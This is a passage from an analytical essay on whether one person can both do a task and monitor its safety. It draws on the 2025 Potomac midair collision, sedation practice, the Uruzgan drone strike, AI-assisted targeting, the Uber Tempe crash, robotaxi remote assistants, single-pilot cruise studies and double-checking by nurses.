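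Failures were also far more common than they would be in a well-maintained aircraft. Each mission in the 2002 experiment lasted about an hour and included eight failures, so a gauge went into the red every seven or eight minutes. A real operator might fly for weeks without seeing a failure, and would have less reason to keep looking. Experiments can't easily run that long, so evidence about rare failures has to come largely from people who do the combined job for a living.

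## Can one person do both? Evidence from control towers, sedation and air strikes

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. One controller was doing two jobs at the time, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

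The local controller handles airplanes that are landing or taking off. The helicopter controller's first listed duty is to keep helicopters, and other aircraft flying by sight, away from those airplanes. Both prevent collisions, but the local controller also does the tower's main task, fitting a queue of departures between the arrivals. When the positions were combined, the person managing that queue also had to protect airliners from helicopters.

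Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position should normally have had its own controller until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. The collision happened at 8:48 p.m. on a Wednesday. A supervisor could combine the positions after considering the weather, traffic and staffing, and the tower had kept them combined since 3:40 that afternoon. The controller on duty at the time of the collision had taken over both at 7:28. That day, the helicopter position had its own controller for only about 80 minutes.

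Staff shortages do not explain this. Three qualified controllers were on a break when the aircraft collided, and the supervisor told investigators that he had enough people to split the positions but saw no need.

The rule weakened from "must be open" in 2016 to "should normally be decombined" in 2024, according to Soper's presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined the positions. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chair, Homendy, told Congress that the board had concluded supervisors were less likely to consider the risk once they no longer had to write down a reason.

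### How the controller's workload grew

| Time before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

At the first peak, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for a second controller. Then a helicopter left the area and he decided he could manage. He later said he would have asked for one if two more helicopters had arrived.

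The second peak was higher and came faster. In the last two minutes, the controller and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions, and he spent 72 seconds talking or listening. A controller that busy has little time to notice that he needs help, let alone ask for it and brief whoever takes over.

Pressure from the main task also helped create the hazard. The tower had asked for at least four miles between arriving airplanes, to leave room for departures, but nine of the 16 arrivals since 8:15 had been closer than that. To make room, the controller asked the jet's crew to switch from the main runway to runway 33, as controllers often did when traffic was heavy. The new approach took the jet across the helicopter route.

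### Handing the safety function to a pilot

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", meaning the crew would keep clear of the jet by eye. The controller agreed, which passed much of the responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart to the helicopter's crew.

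The instructor was also busy, supervising another pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles in gusty wind. In the 47 seconds before the controller's message, he had made a radio report, corrected the pilot's altitude and use of the pedals, told her to begin a turn and pointed out a crane. The board thinks he answered the controller out of habit, without identifying the jet. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south, each visible only as a point of light. Interference had also cut the word "circling" from the controller's message, so the crew missed a clue that the jet would turn across their path.

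In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, another presentation to the board, Wilson (2026) warns that controllers could overestimate how much a helicopter crew had seen. Visual separation had worked so often that the controller had little reason to doubt the crew's reply.

The controller meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter as well, but he cleared another airplane for takeoff, dealt with two more helicopters, and never got back to the jet. He had judged that the jet would land before the helicopter reached its path.

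### What the conflict alert did

An automatic alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller was finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter and responded about six seconds later. He asked whether the Army crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. As he gave the instruction, someone in the Army helicopter pressed a microphone button, which blocked the words "pass behind that".

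FAA procedures called for the controller to alert both crews, giving each the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction such as to turn or climb. According to the board, asking a question took less thought than composing that alert, and the controller had little attention to spare.

He had also heard many alerts that night, and the sound is audible behind 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the collision. The system uses three methods to detect conflicts but presents every alert the same way, so the controller has to work out how serious each one is. Homendy cites a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which covered 607 alerts at 22 facilities, and puts the share of nuisance alerts at 81% to 87%. When controllers in that study did act, they had usually started before the alert sounded.

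Supporters of a single operator count on alarms like this one to make up for divided attention. The alarm detected the conflict, but the same overloaded person still had to diagnose it and respond.

### The assistant and the supervisor

The controller had an assistant whose duties included warning him of conflicts and watching the traffic near the runways. Combining the positions gave her the extra duty of monitoring the helicopter frequency along with the airplane frequency. Shortly before the collision, she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. According to the factual part of the final report, she turned to her notes after the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. According to the board's analysis, she was already writing when the alert sounded.

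The board concluded that she should have watched the aircraft first and done the paperwork later. But splitting the positions would have reduced her workload too. Ninety seconds before the collision, she and the local controller would have had seven airplanes to follow, and a helicopter controller would have had the other five aircraft.

The supervisor was listening to the radio on a loudspeaker and looking out of the window. He remembered the tower handling only one helicopter at a time in the hour before the collision, but there were at least three at every count in the table. He had been supervising for more than two hours and working in the tower for more than four. Controllers were entitled to regular breaks, but supervisors were not, and the board thought he had probably become less alert.

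### How much did combining the positions matter?

The board found that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance, and that the traffic called for two controllers. It was more cautious about whether a second controller would have prevented the collision, concluding that with separate staffing the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory".

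That caution seems right. A controller handling only five helicopters would have had more time to follow each one and to describe the jet's position. But the instructor would still have been looking at a cluster of lights, and the two controllers would have had to tell each other about their traffic. Some controllers at the tower preferred to combine the positions when helicopter traffic was light because it avoided this coordination, and one said it helped him "build a bigger picture".

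The combined positions are also only one of several causes listed in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. The board first listed the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the wider system's reliance on visual separation. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff had proposed moving or removing the route. If the route had been better placed, the same controller overload might not have led to a collision. The helicopter was also flying at about 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet low, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of such errors.

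Researchers cannot tell from a single accident how much combining the positions raises the risk. Comparing close calls in hours with one controller and hours with two would help, but it could easily mislead. Supervisors are supposed to combine the positions when traffic is light, so those hours might look safer only because they are quieter. The board has asked the FAA to require every tower to record why supervisors combine the positions, which would help researchers allow for this.

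### Who watches a sedated patient?

Clinicians sedate patients millions of times a year, so medicine should provide better statistics. Sedatives can slow or stop a patient's breathing while a dentist is focused on removing a tooth or a doctor on examining a colon.

Professional rules generally require a second person. For moderate sedation, in which patients still respond to speech or touch, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' 2018 guidelines call for someone other than the clinician doing the procedure to monitor the patient throughout. Once the patient is stable, this person may help with minor tasks that they can interrupt. They could pass a swab, for example, but not press on a bleeding wound, because they could not safely let go.

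The rules are stricter for deep sedation, in which patients may respond only to repeated or painful stimulation and may need help breathing. In 2019 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry said a child under deep sedation in a dental office needs a qualified anaesthesia provider who takes no part in the dental work.

Many American oral surgeons direct the anaesthetic while they operate, and a trained assistant watches the patient. This separates monitoring from surgery, but if the patient stops breathing, the surgeon still has to stop operating, work out what is wrong and lead the rescue. Supporters of this model point to surgeons' training in anaesthesia and their practised teams. They also argue that requiring a second specialist would make treatment more expensive and harder to get.

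The outcome figures look reassuring. Perrott and colleagues (2003) followed 34,191 patients of oral surgeons, most of them under deep sedation or general anaesthesia. About 1.3% had complications, nearly all minor, two needed hospital care and none died. But a study of this size can easily miss a rare cause of death. When researchers see no deaths among $n$ patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which here is:

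$$\frac{3}{34{,}191} \approx \frac{1}{11{,}400}$$

The surgeons' own insurer had a much larger sample, with 113 deaths or brain injuries in about 39.4 million anaesthetics from 2000 to 2013, or one in roughly 349,000. But an insurer may not hear of every case, and the count has no comparison group of similar patients with a separate anaesthetist.

If the insurer's figure is right and a separate anaesthetist would halve the risk, a trial would need about 16 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Even at that size, there would be only around 47 deaths or brain injuries in the group without a separate anaesthetist and 24 in the group with one.

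Studies of endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the gut with a flexible camera, have larger samples. Rex and colleagues (2009) found four deaths in 646,080 cases where the endoscopist, not an anaesthetist, directed sedation with propofol. Wernli and colleagues (2016) studied about three million colonoscopies and found that complications were 13% more common when an anaesthesia specialist took part. This does not show that the specialists caused harm, because they may have had sicker patients or sedated them more deeply.

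The two studies mostly compare different kinds of separate monitor, because a nurse usually watches the patient when an endoscopist directs the sedation. They provide much better evidence about how qualified the monitor needs to be than about what happens without one, so neither settles whether the operator should also be the monitor.

Low blood oxygen is common enough for a small trial to study. Qadeer and colleagues (2009) monitored 247 patients during long endoscopies using capnography, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out. The medical team learned promptly of any abnormal breathing in one group, but only of long pauses in the other. Oxygen fell too low in 46% of the first group and 69% of the second. This is good evidence that earlier information about breathing helps. But most episodes of low oxygen do no lasting harm, so the trial cannot show how many deaths better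 monitoring would prevent.

### The Uruzgan air strike

Some military operations already have separate observers. On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan soldiers were operating near the village of Khod in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. Several miles away, a Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada followed three vehicles. The ground commander believed they held insurgents trying to outflank him. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

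Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes how analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, called screeners, were also following the vehicles. They did not fly the drone or command the troops, so they could concentrate on the pictures.

According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, investigators found that people had seen two children among the vehicles before the strike, and that the drone's operators "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians.

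The released transcript of the crew's conversations shows how the warning weakened. The screeners sent their observations to the crew by text, and the crew spoke by radio to the airman who coordinated air support for the ground commander. When a screener reported at least one child, members of the crew doubted it and complained that the screeners were too quick to report children. When the crew later told the airman about two possible children, he asked their ages, and the crew described them as adolescents or teenagers. That description made it easier to regard them as possible fighters.

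So the screeners' warning had to pass through the people whose judgement it was supposed to check. In the solvent factory, this would be like Ben being able to reach the owner only through Ana. The screeners also worked from the same video as the crew and had no authority to stop the strike.

The command posts should have provided another check, but the investigation found that they failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not hostile. The commander had waited several hours before ordering the attack, so haste does not explain this well. A US Air Force (2010) statement on the findings cites problems with communication, experience and decisions among units in the air and on the ground.

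The investigation is strong evidence that warning signs existed and did not reach the commander in a useful form. It cannot show that a direct line from the screeners would have changed his decision, because he expected an attack and might have discounted a report of children, as the crew did. It also provides little evidence of how often screeners prevent strikes, because strikes that never happen rarely lead to public investigations.

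### Reviewing targets that software suggests

With AI-assisted targeting, software may do some of the searching that the Predator crew did by eye, and a person reviews its suggestions. The most detailed public account is about Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

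One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could approve 180 names in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong if that error rate held. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch a woman marked in error, but not a male rescue worker whose phone use resembled a militant's. Although the reviewer was separate from the software, the check covered very few of the ways the software could fail.

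Software also helped estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. According to the officers, if the army thought half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the program counted a house of ten people as having five. They said the army often did not watch the house to check who was there.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and military orders. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the officers were anonymous and the targeting records are secret. Reviewers could also have been required to examine each target independently and still have spent only 20 seconds on each name.

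Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed a narrower use of AI in February 2024. She told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software. If those figures hold in combat, reviewers who have time to look can improve on the software's accuracy.

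They may have less time as the software improves. A 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that the same corps could use about 20 people to match the work of a targeting cell that needed about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison measures output and does not show how many of the software's mistakes those 20 people would catch. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not set a minimum time for reviewing a target or require a second reviewer.

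The United States had begun to build a separate staff for protecting civilians. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The following year, the Pentagon adopted a plan to place civilian-harm specialists in its commands and set up a centre to support them. Under the plan, commanders were also to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, which fairly describes what went wrong in Uruzgan.

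In early 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon was preparing to close the centre and a related policy office. Comparing civilian deaths before and after such a change could not isolate its effect, because deaths also depend on where the United States is fighting and how intensely. The specialists' influence was also limited, because they could advise a commander against a strike but could not stop it.

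## Does a person who only watches catch the errors?

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists had time to look for mistakes because other people were running the mission. This free attention is the main benefit of hiring a dedicated monitor, but its value depends on how the monitor uses it during hours when there is nothing to find.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on an anti-submarine patrol could keep watch before missing too much. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a device he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second, and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. Only 12 of the roughly 1,800 movements in each half hour were double jumps.

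Volunteers who watched for two hours missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Most of the decline came between the first and second half hours, so cutting a four-hour watch to two hours would probably do little to reduce misses.

Mackworth also found ways to prevent the decline. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their starting performance. Telling volunteers after each double jump whether they had caught it also helped. A telephone call partway through, asking them to do better, restored their performance for a while. Tired eyes cannot fully explain the decline, because a telephone call does not rest the eyes.

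Watching a pointer on a blank dial is duller than most real work, so Mackworth's experiment may exaggerate the problem. But his volunteers had a signal to detect every two and a half minutes on average, and most safety monitors wait far longer.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a laboratory version of X-ray baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report something.

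Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added breast scans with known results to the ordinary workload of a hospital, where very few scans show cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same scans in a test where half showed cancer. Shorter shifts would not solve this, because cancer is just as rare in the first ten minutes of a shift as in the last.

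People who supervise unmanned vehicles also have long stretches with little to do. Cummings and colleagues (2013) gave people a four-hour simulation in which the vehicles needed help only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the session. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best. He returned to the screen often enough to deal with whatever had come up.

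His method works if problems develop slowly enough that the operator can look away and still catch them in time. Ben could probably look away from the thermometer for a minute while the solvent warmed, but someone watching a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to react.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over if necessary.

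Until a few months earlier, the car would have carried two employees. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, the one in the driver's seat watched how the car drove and kept their hands and feet near the controls. The other looked out for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the operations centre. Uber began to phase out the second role in autumn 2017, and the operator in the crash began working alone on 25 October.

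She had driven the same test loop 73 times. Her shift ran from 4:00 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. Uber's rules allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a required break, whereas the performance of Mackworth's volunteers fell after half an hour of watching.

The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what happened next.

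| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object, and the system assumed it was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The system switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
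| 1.5 | She became an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She became a bicycle directly in the car's path, too close to steer around, and the system suppressed its response for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing the road. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

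Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if braking within set limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

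When the suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. At 45 miles an hour and within Uber's braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, though, hard braking from the 1.2-second point could have reduced the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to about 20. The bigger failure was that the system had detected Herzberg but did not recognise the danger for about four seconds.

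The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two engineering reasons: the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Early accounts had instead cited a fear of erratic braking. Uber solved both engineering problems after the crash by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. Although Volvo ran the simulations itself, the results suggest that its emergency braking would probably have saved her.

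In-car video shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also cites Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency.

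### Bundling or the weakness of watching?

The software shows the danger of giving one component several functions. The same system identified objects, predicted their paths, drove the car and decided whether there was an emergency. When it misjudged Herzberg's path, it drove towards her and also failed to brake. Because the Volvo's own automatic braking was turned off, only the operator could correct the mistake.

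The operator's failure is mostly evidence about how well people monitor, because the software was driving and her job was close to a dedicated monitor's. She also had to tag errors and unusual events on a tablet, but she last used it more than 19 minutes before the crash, and it didn't prompt her for input after that. The crash would be a good argument against combining the two duties if the tablet had been holding her attention, but she was looking at something unrelated to her work.

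Uber already had a rule against using a phone while driving. Operators could lose their jobs for breaking it, and posters near the drivers' lounge reminded them. But Uber's bonus scheme graded them on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required them to notice hazards. The operator in this case had won the scheme's award for the last quarter of 2017.

A second employee might have seen Herzberg or, more easily, noticed the phone, which the operator had with her for the whole trip. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in every car. It also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and two hours without a break, monitored them for distraction in real time, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and drove no faster than 25 miles an hour. Uber made these sensible changes all at once, so we can't tell from its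 later record how much the second person helped.

### Robotaxi monitors and remote staff

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. By early 2026, Tesla had reported about 14 crashes there to federal regulators, most of them with an employee on board, and had begun to offer some rides without an employee in the car.

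Those crashes do not show that the monitors were useless. Other drivers may have caused some of them, Tesla withheld most of the details from the public, and nobody has published a count of the crashes that monitors prevented. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company removed the monitors because they had few errors left to catch or because they cost money.

Waymo carries most of its passengers with no employee in the car, and remote assistants help in ambiguous situations. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if some of the cars are parked. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for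 one per 30.

Waymo's assistants answer questions that the cars send. They are not meant to watch the cars, and nobody could watch 43 at once. Each car remains responsible for driving, so it keeps the safety function of detecting danger. An assistant can help only with problems that the car has detected. In Tempe, an assistant could have helped only if Uber's software had sent a question about the object whose category kept changing.

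A human assistant can also make the outcome worse by giving the wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. According to the accident board's preliminary report, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

As with drones, the number of cars that one person can support depends on how often they need help. If an assistant has 43 cars, each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the assistant is busy for about 21 minutes an hour. If each car starts sending four requests an hour, the work takes 86 minutes, and the queue grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can cross a junction with dead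 lights, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation first. Waymo said a spike in requests had created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Most of this reduction is probably due to the driving software. The record suggests that a company doesn't need a person watching each car if the software is good enough, but it provides little evidence of how many mistakes a watching person would catch.

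### Does a second pilot help?

Aircraft manufacturers want one pilot to fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The EASA study included two small simulator experiments to help judge whether this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, which took place in an Airbus A320 simulator. The researchers planned to test ten crews twice each but could recruit only five, who came once. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. From 6:30 a.m., the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat.

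Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. The two who flew alone for the full two and a half hours also reported a lot of boredom. The early start probably made the captains more tired, and the experiment banned caffeine and snacks, which they said they would normally have used to stay alert. Some moved around less, or called the cabin and air traffic control less often, because they did not want to wake their colleague.

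For the other three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. These crews pushed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose first officer had been awake for about an hour. One of the newly woken first officers did not feel fit to act, and his captain did both jobs and checked his own work. There were too few crews to test for statistical significance.

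In the second experiment, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, gave nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator two problems each: a passenger who became increasingly ill, and the failure of two hydraulic systems. This time a first officer flew alone while the captain rested. In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. In four of those eight, the crew chose a different airport once the captain was back.

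One first officer chose Lisbon, where he would have had to land with a strong tailwind because the runway was closed in the other direction. The closure was in the notices pilots receive, but he recognised the mistake only when he discussed the decision with his captain.

This is fairly good evidence that a second pilot can catch a bad decision. It is weaker evidence about how often a second pilot would do so, because no crew had both pilots on duty from the start of the problem. Two pilots together might have chosen some of the same airports at first and then changed their minds. The captains also had not actually been asleep. They had waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and returned about two minutes after the first officer called them.

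A pilot who has just woken up may be much less useful. The study's final report, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), says sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel on waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

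The second pilot also checks that the first is still able to fly. In one older study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. The final report found no automatic system that does this as well as a second pilot. Sensors that track eyelids can detect drowsiness, but they may fail in poor light or when a pilot wears sunglasses. A system that looks for illogical control inputs has few inputs to check during a cruise, when the pilot may do nothing for a long time. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations (2025)*, a journal commentary, also describes such sensors as unavailable or not reliable enough.

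*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases in which a pilot became incapacitated, leading to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airlines there were 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely in all of them. The aircraft and operations differed in many ways, and single-pilot cases that ended well may be missing from the data, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. It is evidence for having a second person who can fly the aircraft, whether or not that person is good at catching errors.

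The researchers could not judge how well the systems for monitoring the pilot and supporting the briefing when the resting pilot returned would work, because the manufacturers did not give them details. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Marsman, Karwal and Simons, 2024) had reviewed the literature on fatigue and boredom, but the final report says there was a lack of evidence about the effects on pilots of long periods alone in a cockpit.

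The final report concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for single-pilot cruise. Regulators require whoever proposes a change to show that it is safe, so missing information counts against the proposal. The conclusion therefore doesn't mean that single-pilot cruise has been shown to be more dangerous, and it could change with better evidence and equipment.

### Two nurses and one drug

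Hospitals have much more experience with second checkers. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. This should catch errors such as the wrong drug or a misplaced decimal point. But it takes both nurses' time, and each may rely on the other to catch mistakes, as Sagan warned about guards.

In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), some nurses checked drugs alone and others in pairs. The researchers had planted two errors. Single nurses caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs caught it every time. Single nurses caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight 9% of the time, compared with 33% for pairs.

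If two nurses each had a 54% chance of catching the vial and worked independently, at least one would catch it 79% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.54)^2 \approx 0.79$$

The same calculation for the dose gives 17%. The pairs did better than the calculated rates on both errors, perhaps because talking through a prescription helps people notice problems. But there were only 43 tests, so chance may explain much of the difference. The pairs still missed two-thirds of the dosing errors.

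The benefits look smaller on real wards. Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared single and double checks on geriatric wards and found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. That is a reduction of about 29%, or roughly one error prevented for every 1,200 doses a second nurse checked.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Where the hospital required a double check, doses that received one were about as likely to contain an error as doses that did not (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the interval is consistent with anything from a useful reduction in errors to a modest increase.

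One likely reason is that the nurses rarely checked independently. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 got one in which the second nurse worked out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. A nurse who is asked "five milligrams, yes?" already knows which answer the first nurse expects.

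Errors were less common when the double check was optional and nurses chose to do one (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may have checked more carefully when they thought a check was worthwhile, or the nurses who asked for checks may have been more careful in general. The study could not separate these explanations.

### When the crew shares a faulty adviser

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in students using a simple flight simulator, some of whom had an automated aid. The aid occasionally failed to report an event that was visible on the gauges. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

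Two studies found no reliable reduction in these errors when people worked in pairs rather than alone, even though either person could check the gauges. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested students in 2000, and Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in 2001. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

In the A350 experiment, by contrast, the captains did help. They came to the problem after the first officer had already chosen an airport, so they could ask why he had chosen it and go through the alternatives. A crew that watches a false warning together receives the same misleading evidence at the same moment, and once one pilot acts on it, the other has a reason to believe it.

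### When human monitors do better

Rotation is the easiest of Mackworth's remedies to copy. EU rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least ten minutes of other work. Uber's limit of two hours without a break was an improvement on four and a half, but most of the decline among Mackworth's volunteers came within the first hour. Rotation also has a drawback when the situation changes quickly, because the person taking over has to learn what is going on.

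People who only watch also need something to find. Airport scanners insert fake weapons into images of real bags and then show screeners whether they caught the fakes. Screeners see threats more often and get the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers. Short periods of doing the job by hand had a similar benefit in the engine-monitoring experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues.

Checking that people are awake or looking is less useful. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a very reliable self-driving car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 28% of the drivers hit it, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Many had seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. A camera that detected the Tempe operator looking at her phone would have solved only part of her problem.

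A second person is more useful if they form their own view first. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each scan, often without seeing each other's conclusions, and some send disagreements to a third. A 2008 review by Taylor and Potts found that double reading with this kind of arbitration detected about 8% more cancers than single reading, while calling back slightly fewer women for further tests. The A350 researchers noted that a captain who heard the first officer's diagnosis before looking at the instruments learned more about the first officer's reasoning, but might also adopt his mistake.

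Even a monitor who notices an error may not speak up. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew had made mistakes. In 31 of them, a pilot who should have been monitoring had failed to notice or challenge an error. The captain was usually flying, so the first officer needed to object. The review covered only accidents, so it leaves out flights on which a first officer spoke up and there was no accident.

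The pilots in the EASA study had full authority to wake their colleague but still worried about doing so without a good reason, especially when the colleague was the captain. A clear rule helped when the hydraulics failed. The procedure told them to call the captain as soon as the aircraft gave a serious warning, and nearly all did so at once. The passenger's illness set off no such warning, and some first officers waited much longer to call. Those who called early reported a lower workload than those who waited.

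## Do separate technical components fail independently?

Automating a checker removes human causes of failure such as boredom on a quiet shift or reluctance to wake the captain. But the checker only helps if it works when the doer fails, and two machines can be wrong at the same time, just as two pilots can.

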